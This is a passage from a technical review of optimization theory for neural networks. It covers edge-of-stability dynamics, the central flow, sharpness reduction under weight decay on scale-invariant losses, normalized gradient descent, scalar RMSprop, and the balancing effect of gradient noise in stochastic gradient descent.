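While x is small, d rises steadily, and once d is positive, the oscillation grows. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the push outweighs the rise and the sharpness falls. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again. A cycle that starts with a smaller oscillation has larger swings later, because the sharpness has longer to rise before the push takes effect. The oscillation adds about x²/η to the loss, which accounts for the spikes in the loss curve.

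With constant α and β these cycles never end. But in experiments with real networks, Damian and his co-authors found that the oscillation settled after a few cycles at |x| = √(2α/β), the size at which the push and the rise cancel. They tested a fully connected and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer on film-review sentences.

Their main conclusion is that gradient descent approximately solves the problem of minimizing the loss subject to a sharpness of at most 2/η. As in the two-weight model, this bias is weaker than one toward the flattest minimum, and the constraint has no effect on a run whose sharpness never reaches 2/η.

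The theorem behind this conclusion compares gradient descent with a path that takes ordinary steps and returns after each one to a set of stable points. It requires α to be positive all along this path and allows only one Hessian eigenvalue near 2/η. It also limits how fast the third derivative changes and requires the gradients of the loss and the sharpness to be sufficiently aligned. The guarantee covers only on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, so it does not prove convergence. With logistic loss, the condition on the third derivative failed in some experiments, and Damian and colleagues needed modified equations to track training. For classification, *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (November 2026) gives a convergence guarantee that holds while the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

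Kreisler and colleagues, who proved a theorem on the sharpness of gradient flow solutions for scalar networks, object that the assumptions fail for those networks. A point in the stable set must have sharpness at most 2/η and a gradient perpendicular to the top eigenvector, which puts it on the valley floor. In scalar networks this set splits into two pieces, one of minima and one of points with positive loss. With three positive weights, the second piece consists of the points where the product is ½ and the two smaller weights are equal. No smooth path inside the set leads from positive loss to zero, so the constrained path cannot describe how training fits the data.

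The two-weight model has the same problem. Its gradient is ρ(v, u), where ρ = uv − 1. At any point with u > v > 0, the gradient is perpendicular to the top eigenvector only if ρ = 0, so every unbalanced point in the set is already a minimum. This objection applies to the theorem, but the push still occurs, as the example at (2, 0.5) shows.

### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid the problem by dropping the second condition. They model only the average position of the iterate, as a smooth curve in continuous time. The unknown in the averaged equation is σ², the squared size of the oscillation, which they determine from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η once it reaches that value. The push cancels the rise in sharpness only when σ² = 2α/β, which is the square of the size at which the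 oscillation settled in the earlier experiments.

Substituting this value gives the central flow. While the sharpness is below 2/η, the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. At 2/η, if following the loss gradient would raise the sharpness, the flow removes the part of the gradient that would raise it and follows the rest. If following the gradient would lower the sharpness, the flow returns to gradient flow and leaves the edge of stability. The loss never increases along the central flow, although it goes up and down at the actual iterates. At any point, the loss falls no faster under the central flow than under gradient flow, because the central flow may use only part of the gradient.

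The method extends to several unstable directions. A covariance matrix Σ then replaces σ² and describes how strongly the weights oscillate in each direction. Three conditions determine Σ: no eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/η, the oscillation must stay within the directions whose eigenvalue equals 2/η, and Σ must be a valid covariance matrix. In a vision transformer trained at η = 0.01, one eigenvalue reached 2/η at about step 2,900 and a second at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the weights throughout, while gradient flow drifted far from them.

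The derivation is heuristic, and the evidence for it is its accuracy in experiments. Cohen and colleagues report that this accuracy declines as the learning rate grows. Large spikes in the loss and higher-order terms in the expansion also cause errors, more often with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, than with squared error.

In the central flow, a larger step size η speeds up the motion and shrinks the region in which the flow must stay, where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Within that region, the flow does not favour flatter weights. At a minimum the loss gradient is zero, so σ² is zero and the flow stops, even if the sharpness is exactly 2/η and flatter minima lie nearby. Gradient descent itself can end at a flatter minimum, because a burst of oscillation takes the sharpness below 2/η before it dies out.

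### What the push does to conserved quantities

The central flow also shows how the edge of stability breaks the conservation laws of gradient flow. Let h be a conserved quantity. Its gradient is perpendicular to ∇L, so the loss term drops out, and with one unstable direction Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis obtain

dh/dt = −½ησ²∇h·∇S.

When h is the imbalance of a hidden unit, ∇h points along the direction of rescaling. Gradient descent therefore changes the imbalance in whichever direction of rescaling lowers the sharpness.

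In the two-weight model the push always favours balance. The formula becomes

dh/dt = −½ησ²h(2 + (u² + v²)/R), with R = √(h²/4 + (2uv − 1)²).

The bracket is positive, so the imbalance shrinks until the oscillation ends, and it generally stops at a nonzero value. In the three runs that Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis report, with step sizes from 0.90 to 0.96, the imbalance stopped at the largest value possible at a stable minimum, which is 0.97 at η = 0.9.

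Gradient descent can end well below this limit when its initial errors are large. From (1.2, 0.2) at η = 0.9, the first step cuts the imbalance from 1.4 to 0.745, and the run ends near 0.52. This start is within the range they used, so at step sizes this large the central flow predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

Larger models have no such simple rule. The matrix product UVᵀ with two hidden units has three conserved quantities, the independent entries of UᵀU − VᵀV. With one unstable direction, the push changes only one combination of them at any instant. But which combination it changes varies during training, and in the experiments no fixed combination stayed conserved for the whole run. Even if the factors are balanced (UᵀU = VᵀV), the push can unbalance them when their oscillations are unequal.

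For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, each unit's imbalance changes at its own rate, and in experiments with three hidden units some of these rates were positive and others negative. A flatter minimum can require an unbalanced unit. In the earlier regression example with inputs (±1, ±10), raising the imbalance at the balanced minimum lowers the sharpness, so gradient descent is pushed away from balance.

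The explicit formula for ReLU networks assumes that no unit switches on or off for any training example during the oscillation. In Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis's longer runs, this assumption failed within ten steps. They continued the central flow by recomputing the Hessian after each switch, but they present this only as an illustration.

### Near the flattest minima

A convergence proof needs more detail than an average path provides. In *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) prove convergence for starts close to the flattest minima. They study squared-error losses with any number of outputs and more weights than outputs, extending an earlier theorem for a single output and correcting an error in that theorem's proof.

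Their main tool is a normal form, a change of coordinates that simplifies the equations of motion. One coordinate, p, gives the position along the manifold of minima. Another, x, measures the oscillation along the top eigenvector. Up to small corrections, each step of gradient descent becomes

p ← p − ζx²∇S(p) and x ← (1 − ηS(p))x + x³,

where ζ is positive and ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness along the manifold. The first equation is the push derived above. In the second, the cubic term stops the oscillation from growing without limit. In the remaining directions across the manifold the displacements shrink exponentially.

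The outcome depends on how the step size η compares with 2/S*, where S* is the lowest sharpness on the manifold near the starting point. In the two-weight model, S* is 2, so the critical step size is 1.

| Step size | Outcome near the flattest minima | Two-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/S* | Converges exponentially to a minimum that is stable but not quite the flattest | At η = 0.9, ends with sharpness between 2 and 2.22 |
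| Equal to 2/S* | Converges to a flattest minimum, with an error that shrinks as 1/√t after t steps | At η = 1, the imbalance is about √(2/t) |
| Slightly above 2/S* | Alternates between two points on either side of a flattest minimum | At η = 1.1, the output alternates between 0.66 and 1.25 |

All three results assume that the weights start with some displacement x along the top eigenvector. Without it, they don't oscillate and settle at a nearby minimum, whatever its sharpness. Below the critical step size, the oscillation lasts until the sharpness is under 2/η, after which x shrinks exponentially. The total remaining push towards flatter minima is then finite, so the weights stop short of the flattest minima unless they started at the same position along the manifold as one of them.

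At the critical step size, the oscillation decays so slowly that the push carries the weights all the way to the flattest minimum. The approach is slow, and in the two-weight model the imbalance is still about 0.014 after 10,000 steps. Above the critical step size, the oscillation never ends. Its size is proportional to √(ηS* − 2), so a step size just above the critical value gives a small cycle.

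The assumptions concern the shape of the loss:

- The minima form a smooth manifold, and the top eigenvalue is unique near the flattest of them.
- The sharpness rises quadratically along the manifold in every direction that leads away from the flattest minima.
- If gradient descent starts close to a flattest minimum and displaced from it only along the top eigenvector, it stays on that line.
- A certain combination of third and fourth derivatives is positive, so that the oscillation levels off, and does not change to first order along the flattest minima.

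None of these conditions refers to a symmetry. However, the only broad class of models for which MacDonald and Vidal verify them is deep matrix factorization, which has many symmetries. They assume that no layer is narrower than the output and that the target matrix has full rank and a unique largest singular value σ₁.

In this class the flattest minima form a manifold. After a suitable rotation, each layer multiplies the target's main direction by σ₁^(1/L), where L is the number of layers. The remaining parts of the layers can be any factorization of the rest of the target, as long as they do not stretch another direction enough to raise the sharpness. For example, two layers of 2×2 matrices have eight weights. Their minima form a four-dimensional manifold, and the flattest ones form a two-dimensional manifold within it. Large steps therefore balance the layers only along the main direction.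 This is why Solution A from the section on gradient flow could be flat despite an imbalance of 3 in one unit.

These theorems are local, so they do not explain how training gets close to the flattest minima. MacDonald and Vidal do not think the theorems describe the edge of stability before the end of training. The theorems also require a smooth model, which excludes ReLU networks.

### Normalized gradient descent

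Ordinary gradient descent stops flattening because its steps shrink along with the gradient. Normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so the k-th step has a length α_k that is independent of the loss. The conservation law then breaks in a more useful way. In the two-weight model, one step gives

h′ = (1 − α_k²/(u² + v²))h.

The error does not appear, so the imbalance keeps shrinking even when the weights are almost at a minimum.

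In *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*, Josz proves that for this model almost every starting point leads to a flattest minimum, (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The step lengths are β/(k + 1)^(1/γ), with γ at least 2 and β sufficiently small. They must go to zero, or the iterate would keep jumping across the valley. They must also shrink slowly enough that the sum of their squares is infinite, or the imbalance would stop shrinking before it reached zero.

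The choice of γ is a compromise between reducing the imbalance quickly and ending with short steps. With β = 0.4 and γ = 4, once the sharpness is near 2, 10,000 steps cut the imbalance by a factor of roughly ten million, but the last steps still have length 0.04. With γ = 2, the last steps are a tenth as long, but the imbalance only halves.

The general theorem replaces the squared imbalance by any function g that is never negative and that satisfies three conditions:

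- The sum of the loss and g goes to infinity as the weights do.
- Gradient flow on the loss never increases g.
- At every minimum of the loss where g is positive, g curves downwards along the directions in which normalized gradient descent steps.

From almost every starting point close enough to a minimum, normalized gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the set of minima where g is zero. Under mild extra conditions, this set contains all the flattest minima, in the Hessian-free sense from the section on gradient flow.

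It covers losses with kinks, as long as their slopes are bounded in every bounded region and they can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, the gradient of |uv − 1| points in the same direction as the gradient of (uv − 1)², so normalized gradient descent takes identical steps on both. More generally, applying a smooth transformation to the loss doesn't affect normalized gradient descent if it preserves the order of the loss values.

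ReLU networks with squared error belong to this class, but the theorem applies only if someone finds a suitable g. Linear symmetries provide conserved quantities that can be used to build candidates for g. The squared imbalance does not always satisfy the theorem's conditions. If it did in matrix factorization, the theorem would exclude flat but unbalanced minima such as solution A, so the condition on curvature must fail there.

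Josz wrote that the convergence of ordinary gradient descent with a large step size could not yet be proved even for the two-weight model, and that only one step size could lead to the model's flattest minima from almost every starting point. MacDonald and Vidal prove such convergence at the critical step size for starting points close to those minima.

### What symmetry contributes

Gradient descent is pushed toward flatter minima only if there is a manifold of minima along which the sharpness S varies. A symmetry is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The tanh unit has such a manifold without rescaling symmetry. Linear regression with more weights than examples also has a manifold of minima, but its Hessian is the same everywhere, so there is no push. If the learning rate η exceeds 2/S in this model, gradient descent diverges because there is no flatter region to move to.

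Rotations, by contrast, are a symmetry that does not affect sharpness. Rotating the hidden units of a two-layer linear network changes the weights but not the function or the distances between weight vectors. Every rotated copy of a minimum therefore has the same sharpness, so oscillation should not favour one copy over another.

Rescaling is different because it stretches some weights and shrinks others. *Product-Stability* (2026) notes that any loss of the form l(xy), where l has a minimum at a non-zero value, has a hyperbola of minima with unbounded sharpness, as the two-weight loss does. Rescaling thus guarantees connected minima that compute the same function but differ greatly in sharpness, which other models may lack. Finite steps then make gradient descent favour some of these minima over others.

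In scale-invariant networks, sharpness falls as the weight norm grows, so part of the push toward lower sharpness increases the norm. This lowers the effective learning rate and tends to end the oscillation. Weight decay shrinks the norm again, and the next section covers how the two effects interact.

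## Gradient descent with weight decay on scale-invariant losses

Oscillation pushes gradient descent towards flatter minima, but with a fixed step size η it stops doing so once the sharpness falls below 2/η. On a scale-invariant loss, weight decay keeps restarting the oscillation. Lyu and colleagues prove that the direction of the weights then keeps moving towards lower spherical sharpness, however small the learning rate. This is the strongest result so far showing that a symmetry can favour flat minima, but the effect also depends on weight decay and finite steps.

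### Without weight decay

Let θ = w/‖w‖ be the direction of the weights and S(θ) the spherical sharpness. The gradient at w is perpendicular to w and equals ∇L(θ)/‖w‖, so a plain gradient step changes the squared length to

‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(θ)‖²/‖w‖².

The weights never get shorter, so the effective learning rate η/‖w‖² never rises.

Suppose training starts near a minimum with an effective learning rate slightly above 2/S, where S is the spherical sharpness. The direction of the weights oscillates around the manifold of minima. Let h be its distance from the manifold and g the length of the gradient of log S along the manifold. The loss gradient on the unit sphere has length about Sh, so each step raises log ‖w‖² by about 4h². Each step also moves the direction by −h²∇log S, as derived in the previous section, which lowers log S by g²h². Both changes reduce the product of the effective learning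 rate and S, and the oscillation dies out after this product drops below 2. Flattening accounts for only a fraction g²/(4 + g²) of the drop, and growth in the weight norm accounts for the rest. The effective learning rate cannot rise again, so no further flattening follows.

### How decay leads to the edge of stability

With weight decay of strength λ, each step replaces w by (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w). Dividing by (1 − ηλ)‖w‖ gives an update for the direction alone:

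θ ← Π(θ − η_eff∇L(θ)), with η_eff = η/((1 − ηλ)‖w‖²),

where Π rescales a vector to length one. This is gradient descent on the unit sphere with a step size η_eff that changes during training. The squared length becomes

(1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(θ)‖²/‖w‖².

Weight decay shrinks the weight norm, while gradient steps increase it. Near a minimum the gradient is tiny, so the norm shrinks and η_eff grows by a factor of about 1 + 2ηλ per step until it reaches 2/S. Ordinary sharpness, S/‖w‖², therefore rises to about 2/η even though the direction of the weights hardly changes. On these losses, the shrinking norm is enough to explain the rise in sharpness that Cohen and colleagues saw before training reached the edge of stability.

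Lyu and colleagues support this account with two theorems. Let M be the largest size of the Hessian on the unit sphere. If ηλ is at most ½ and η_eff starts below about 1/(π²M), then within

(1/(2ηλ)) · ln(‖w₀‖²/(π²Mη))

steps, the squared gradient on the sphere falls to at most 8π⁴M²ηλ. Such a point is nearly stationary, but it could be a saddle or a poor local minimum. The other theorem starts within a distance of order √(ηλ) of a local minimum θ*, with η_eff at most 2/M. It also requires the squared gradient near θ* to be at least proportional to the excess loss. If ηλ is small enough, η_eff later comes within order √(ηλ) of 2/S(θ*), while the direction is still that close to θ*.

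### A run with three weights

To illustrate what happens next, Lyu and colleagues use the loss

2 − (x + y)/√(x² − xy + y²).

The minima are the points with x = y > 0, and z has no effect on the loss. On the unit sphere, the spherical sharpness of a minimum is 6/(1 − z²), so the flattest minimum is at z = 0. The direction is at the edge of stability when r² = 3η/(1 − ηλ), where r is the length of the (x, y) part of the weights.

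They started at (0.3, 1.3, 1.2) with η = 0.5 and λ = 0.08, for which the edge is at r² = 1.56. The table follows the update from there. The swing is the angle in radians between (x, y) and the line x = y, and the last column gives the spherical sharpness of the minimum with the same ratio z/r.

| Step | Swing | r² | Spherical sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.78 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 2.01 | 10.0 |
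| 5 | 0.02 | 1.51 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.06 | 9.6 |
| 12 | 0.27 | 1.25 | 8.6 |
| 14 | 0.16 | 1.61 | 7.7 |

The swings shrink while r² is above the edge, 1.56. Decay lowers r² by about 8% per step, so r² falls below the edge at step 5, and the swings then grow. By step 11 the gradient lengthens (x, y) faster than decay shortens it, and by step 14 r² is above the edge again. Most of the flattening happens in the few steps with large swings.

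The loss has no gradient along z, so weight decay shrinks z by 4% at every step. Decay also shrinks r, but the oscillation restores it, so the ratio z/r tends to zero. After 50 steps the spherical sharpness is about 6.1, close to its minimum of 6. Under gradient flow with the same decay, z and r shrink at the same rate, and the direction ends at the minimum with spherical sharpness 10.9.

### The sharpness-reduction theorem

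The main theorem describes the same motion for general losses. It compares the direction θ with a smooth path ζ(τ) that stays on the manifold of minima and obeys

dζ/dτ = −2∇log S(ζ)/(4 + g²),

where ∇ takes only the component along the manifold and g is the length of ∇log S(ζ). The path always moves in the direction in which spherical sharpness falls fastest. After t steps, the direction of the weights is close to ζ(ηλt). The distance between them is at most of order (ηλ)^(1/4), up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of 1/(ηλ). This holds for T/(ηλ) steps, where T is any fixed length of the path, with a probability that tends to 1 as ηλ goes to zero.

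The product ηλ is the intrinsic learning rate. One unit of τ takes 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 20,000 when η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005.

Along the path, the log of spherical sharpness S falls at the rate 2g²/(4 + g²) per 1/(ηλ) steps. This rate is always below 2, so S can fall by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4 in that time. The weight norm sets this limit because ‖w‖² is about ηS/2 at the edge of stability, so S can fall only as fast as weight decay can shrink ‖w‖².

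Ordinary sharpness stays near 2/η throughout because S and ‖w‖² fall together, so a plot of it would show no flattening. The training loss averages about ηλS/(4 + g²) above its minimum and declines slowly as S falls.

The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches the flattest minimum, because the path can stop at any point where S is stationary along the manifold, such as a local minimum of S.

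### How the proof works

The proof tracks φ, the minimum on the manifold that gradient flow would reach from the current direction. Kreisler and colleagues used the same technique for scalar networks. The displacement x = θ − φ is almost perpendicular to the manifold, and each step multiplies it by approximately I − η_eff H, where H is the Hessian at φ.

At the edge of stability, this matrix has an eigenvalue close to −1 along the top eigenvector of H. Its other eigenvalues across the manifold lie strictly between −1 and 1, so repeated multiplication shrinks the corresponding components, as in the power method for finding a leading eigenvector. The component along a direction with 90% of the top curvature shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step, and one along a direction with half the top curvature disappears almost at once. After this phase, the displacement is h along the top eigenvector,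 and it changes sign at every step.

Each pair of steps then moves φ by −2h²∇log S, so the speed of the drift depends on how large h is. Let δ = η_eff S − 2. One step multiplies the size of h by 1 + δ, so log |h| changes by about δ per step. Decay raises η_eff S while the oscillation lowers it, and δ therefore changes by about

4ηλ − 2(4 + g²)h²

per step. These two rules describe a ball that rolls without friction in a valley. Its position is log |h|, its velocity is δ, and the last expression is its acceleration. When the swings are small, the acceleration is positive and they eventually start to grow. When they are large, it is negative and they eventually start to shrink. Because the ball conserves its energy, the motion repeats.

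Over a full cycle δ returns to its starting value, so its changes add up to zero. The average of h² must then be 2ηλ/(4 + g²), whatever the cycle's size. Multiplying this average by −∇log S gives the average drift per step, which is ηλ times the velocity of the path in the theorem.

Averaging works because the cycles are much faster than the drift. A small cycle takes about 2.2/√(ηλ) steps, while a substantial drift takes about 1/(ηλ). At ηλ = 0.0001 these are about 220 and 10,000 steps. The rules above are only approximate, so most of the technical work in the proof is showing that the errors do not build up. Lyu and colleagues prove that the energy, and therefore the size of the cycles, stays bounded for all T/(ηλ) steps.

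### What the assumptions exclude

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The loss has four continuous derivatives | ReLU networks |
| Scaling all the weights together leaves the loss unchanged | Networks with unnormalized output layers or learnable gains, including standard transformers |
| The minima form a smooth manifold, and the loss curves upwards in every direction across it | Points where two manifolds of minima cross, and minima around which the loss grows more slowly than quadratically |
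| The top eigenvalue of the Hessian is unique | Oscillation in several directions at once |
| Training starts near the manifold, at the edge of stability, with a tiny random displacement | The early part of training, and starts exactly at a minimum |
| Each step uses the full training set | Stochastic gradient descent |
| ηλ is sufficiently small | Any guarantee for particular values of η and λ |

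Some of these restrictions matter less than others. Smooth activations such as GELU satisfy the first condition, and small changes to common image networks make them fully scale-invariant. The random displacement can be extremely small, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that rounding errors provide it in practice. Without it, the gradient is exactly zero, so the weights shrink but their direction never changes.

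The assumption that the largest eigenvalue is unique is harder to justify, because lowering that eigenvalue tends to bring it down to the next one. Lyu and his co-authors saw spherical sharpness fall even when several eigenvalues tied for the largest, but their proof does not cover such ties.

A tie can arise in networks that normalize every layer. Rescaling any single layer's weights leaves the loss unchanged, so spherical sharpness depends on how the total squared norm is divided between layers. Suppose two layers contribute separate curvatures of 9/‖w₁‖² and 1/‖w₂‖², with ‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² = 1. An equal split gives a spherical sharpness of 18. The split that minimizes it, with ‖w₁‖² = 0.9, gives 10 and makes the two curvatures equal. The network computes the same function in both cases, so spherical sharpness can fall without the function changing.

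The size of ηλ limits how much the theorem can predict about real training. The proof gives no explicit threshold for ηλ, and the error shrinks only as its fourth root. Ignoring constants, ηλ = 0.00005 gives an error of about 0.08 on a sphere of radius 1. An error of 0.01 would require ηλ = 10⁻⁸ and about 100 million steps for one unit of the path. Lyu and colleagues also report that spherical sharpness falls at moderate learning rates and before training nears a manifold of minima, but their theory does not explain either observation.

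### Why small steps do not reproduce gradient flow

For products of weights, the flattening at small step sizes was proportional to η, so it went to zero as η did. On a scale-invariant loss with weight decay, a smaller η delays the flattening but does not remove it.

Gradient descent follows gradient flow closely only while η_eff S is well below 2. A small η makes this true at the start of training, but weight decay then shrinks ‖w‖² until η_eff reaches 2/S, however small η is. Under gradient flow, the weights can keep shrinking without oscillation.

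The table is for the three-weight loss with λ = 0.01, with gradient descent started next to a minimum with r = 1. Training time is η times the number of steps, which allows comparison with gradient flow.

| η | Training time until the edge | Steps until the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 175 | 17,500 |
| 0.0001 | 406 | 4.1 million |
| 0.000001 | 636 | 636 million |

Each reduction of η by a factor of 100 adds 230 units of training time. Once the run is at the edge, z/r falls by a factor of e every 100 units, whatever the value of η. Up to any fixed training time, gradient descent therefore approaches gradient flow as η goes to zero. For any fixed η, though, the two end at different minima. Results about gradient flow at infinite time need not carry over to gradient descent with small steps, because the answer depends on whether η goes to zero or time goes to infinity first.

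### Linear regression with batch normalization

Lyu and colleagues apply the theorem to the batch-normalized regression problem from the section on gradient flow, which has many exact fits. They normalize w·x over the whole training set, then fix the mean and standard deviation of the outputs to those of the targets. The model is still linear in x, with coefficients

w̃ = σ_y w/s,

where σ_y is the standard deviation of the targets and s that of w·x over the training set. Rescaling w leaves w̃ unchanged.

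One can calculate the spherical sharpness directly. Since outputs and targets have the same mean and variance, the mean squared error is 2σ_y²(1 − c), where c is the correlation between w·x and the targets. Expanding this around c = 1 gives

S = 2κ‖w̃‖²

at every minimum. The constant κ depends only on the data. It is the largest variance that any unit direction of the inputs has once the part proportional to the targets is gone. The flattest minimum is thus the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. Lyu and his co-authors prove that the sharpness-reduction path converges to this minimum-norm solution from every starting point on the manifold.

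The mechanism is the same as in the three-weight run. We can split w into a part p in the span of the centred inputs (the inputs minus their mean) and a part q perpendicular to all of them. The loss depends only on p, so the gradient never changes q, and weight decay multiplies q by 1 − ηλ at every step. The standard deviation s also depends only on p, and the edge of stability is at s² ≈ ηκσ_y². Oscillation therefore keeps p from vanishing while q shrinks to zero, and the coefficients tend to the minimum-norm fit.

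For example, suppose the four training inputs are (a, b, a), where a and b are each 1 or −1, and the target is a. The third coordinate duplicates the first, so every coefficient vector (k, 0, 1 − k) fits exactly, with spherical sharpness 2(k² + (1 − k)²). The sharpness is 2 at (1, 0, 0) and falls to its minimum of 1 at (½, 0, ½). Gradient descent that starts next to (1, 0, 0) is near (0.68, 0, 0.32) after one unit of the path and near (0.53, 0, 0.47) after three. Gradient flow from (1, 0, 0) stays there with or without decay. The solutions (1, 0, 0) and (½, 0, ½) agree on all the training data, but for the new input (1, 0, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts ½.

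Weight decay selects the smallest coefficients only because it keeps returning training to the edge of stability. Penalizing the length of w does not select them directly, because that length has no effect on w̃.

### Fixed steps and growing steps

With a fixed effective learning rate, the flattening would stop early. For example, if we rescale the weights to length one after every step and use a constant step size of 0.25 on the three-weight loss, every minimum with spherical sharpness below 8 is stable. A run that comes close to a minimum of sharpness 7 stays there, although the flattest minimum has sharpness 6. Weight decay prevents this by raising the effective learning rate whenever the oscillation fades.

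A growing learning rate can do the same without any decay. Let w_t be the weights after t steps with decay and define v_t = w_t/(1 − ηλ)^t, which has the same direction. Since the gradient scales inversely with the length of the weights, v_t follows plain gradient descent with a learning rate that grows by a factor of (1 − ηλ)⁻² at every step. At ηλ = 0.0001, that is 0.02% per step. This growing rate is Li and Arora's exponential schedule. *Position* (2025), a paper on measures of generalization, gives a version for stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which a rising learning rate and weaker decay replace a fixed learning rate and stronger decay. The flattening therefore depends on an effective step that keeps growing when the gradients are small, not on a penalty on large weights as such.

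### A second derivation

Damian and colleagues reach the same preference from their view of gradient descent as minimizing the loss under a cap on sharpness. Here the full objective is L(w) + ½λ‖w‖², and its sharpness is S(θ)/‖w‖² + λ. Requiring this to be at most 2/η gives

‖w‖² ≥ ηS(θ)/(2 − ηλ).

The penalty favours the shortest weights that the constraint allows. Substituting that length leaves a problem in the direction alone, which is to minimize

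L(θ) + ηλS(θ)/(2(2 − ηλ)).

Their printed coefficient for S is twice as large, which does not affect the conclusion. For small ηλ the extra term is about ηλS/4, so fitting the data takes priority, and spherical sharpness determines the choice between directions that fit equally well.

Their formula for the size of the oscillation also agrees with the average in the proof by Lyu and colleagues. In the previous section, the oscillation settled where x² = 2α/β. On a scale-invariant loss, weight decay alone produces α, which is about 4λ/η at a minimum on the edge, and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. Converting 2α/β to the unit sphere gives 2ηλ/(4 + g²), where the 4 comes from the sharpness gradient's component along w and the g² from its component along the manifold.

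Damian and colleagues call their derivation heuristic. They check that scale-invariant losses satisfy several of the conditions of their general theorem, including a positive α. But the theorem covers only on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, which is about 1/(2√(ηλ)) here. At ηλ = 0.0001 this is about 50 steps, less than one cycle, while the drift along the manifold takes thousands of steps.

### Scalar RMSprop

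The same cycle can occur without scale invariance if the optimizer itself adjusts the step size. RMSprop divides each step by a running estimate of recent gradient size. Lyu and colleagues analyze a variant with one estimate v for all the weights:

w ← w − (η/√v)∇L(w) and v ← βv + (1 − β)‖∇L(w)‖².

Small gradients lower v and raise the effective step η/√v, while large gradients raise v and lower the step. In gradient descent with weight decay on a scale-invariant loss, 1/η_eff² follows almost the same update rule as v, with β = (1 − ηλ)⁴ and a correction that is negligible when ηλ is small. The same proof covers both cases.

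For scalar RMSprop with β = 1 − Cη², where C is a constant, the weights follow a path along the manifold of minima that obeys

dζ/dτ = −∇log S(ζ)/(4 + (2/C)g²),

with η² units of τ per step. Here S is ordinary sharpness, and the loss need not be scale-invariant. The other conditions on the loss and on the start remain. On the two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)², for instance, this path leads along the curve uv = 1 towards the balanced minimum (1, 1).

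The theorem ties β closely to η. At η = 0.01 and C = 2, β is 0.9998, so v averages over roughly the last 5,000 steps. The theorem does not cover the usual form of RMSprop, which keeps a separate estimate for each weight.

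## Stochastic gradient descent and the effect of gradient noise

Full-batch gradient descent stops changing the imbalance once the error vanishes, but with random batches the imbalance can keep changing. Unless the network fits every example exactly, the batch gradients at a minimum average to zero but are not all zero. In networks with a rescaling symmetry, these nonzero gradients keep moving the weights along the curve of equivalent minima, towards the point where the gradients are least noisy. Whether that point is also flat depends on the data.

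### The law of balance

Take a hidden unit with incoming weights a and outgoing weights b, and let p and q be the gradients of the loss on one batch with respect to a and b. The rescaling symmetry holds for each example separately, so a·p = b·q for every batch. As in the two-weight model, the terms in η therefore cancel in the imbalance ‖a‖² − ‖b‖², and one step changes it by exactly

η²(‖p‖² − ‖q‖²).

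On average, the imbalance rises if the incoming weights have larger batch gradients than the outgoing weights, and falls if they have smaller ones. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, so the imbalance stops changing on average when the gradient noise in the two layers is equal. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call this the law of balance. They derive it in continuous time, treating stochastic gradient descent as gradient flow plus random noise of strength η/B.

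The drift always leads towards the balanced point. Let P and Q be the averages of ‖p‖² and ‖q‖². Rescaling the weights to ca and b/c changes these averages to P/c² and c²Q. As c grows, the imbalance rises and the difference P/c² − c²Q falls, so the drift is positive below one value of c and negative above it. That value satisfies c⁴ = P/Q and also minimizes the total noise P/c² + c²Q.

Random fluctuations do not affect the result much, because the terms in η cancel for every batch, not just on average. In a simulation by Ziyin, Li and Ueda, noise added independently to each weight made the imbalance wander without limit, while batch noise shrank it to zero.

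### Equal noise and equal norms

In the two-weight model, the gradient noise on the two weights is equal only when |u| = |v|, because the gradients for u and v are gv and gu, where g is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to uv. Each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²g², as in full-batch descent, but g no longer shrinks to zero. Suppose the input is always 1 and the targets are 1 plus a random error of variance 1. With η = 0.01 and batches of 10, each step near the minimum removes about 0.001% of the imbalance, so cutting it by a factor of e takes about 100,000 steps. Noise then leads to the flattest minimum, as weight decay does, and Ziyin and colleagues show that the decay rates from noise and weight decay add together.

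The norms generally differ when a unit has several inputs or outputs. Consider a linear unit at a minimum, where the remaining errors are label noise that is independent of the inputs. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and N that of the label noise. The gradient for a is the input times the error weighted by b, and the gradient for b is the error times a·x. The noise is therefore equal when

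tr(Σ)·bᵀNb = tr(N)·aᵀΣa,

where tr is the trace. If inputs and errors both vary equally in all directions, the squared norms are in proportion to the numbers of inputs and outputs. A unit with 100 inputs and 10 outputs then ends with incoming weights whose squared norm is ten times that of its outgoing weights.

Such an imbalance can make the minimum flatter. In the earlier regression example with inputs (±1, ±10), gradient flow from very small weights ended at b = 1 and w₁ = 1, with sharpness 200. With independent label noise, the condition above gives w₁⁴ = 101, so b ≈ 0.315 and w₁ ≈ 3.17. The sharpness is then 20.3, close to the lowest possible value of 20.1.

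Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, find the same tendency with real images, using a linear network with one hidden unit trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. They prove that a stochastic step raises the expected imbalance more than a full-batch step from the same point, as long as the imbalance is below a certain threshold. It stayed below that threshold in all their runs. For n training examples and batch size B, the extra increase is proportional to (n − B)/(B(n − 1)), which is largest for single-example batches and zero for the full batch. Sharpness in this network falls as the imbalance rises, so smaller batches should end at flatter minima, though they point out that comparing single steps does not fully prove this.

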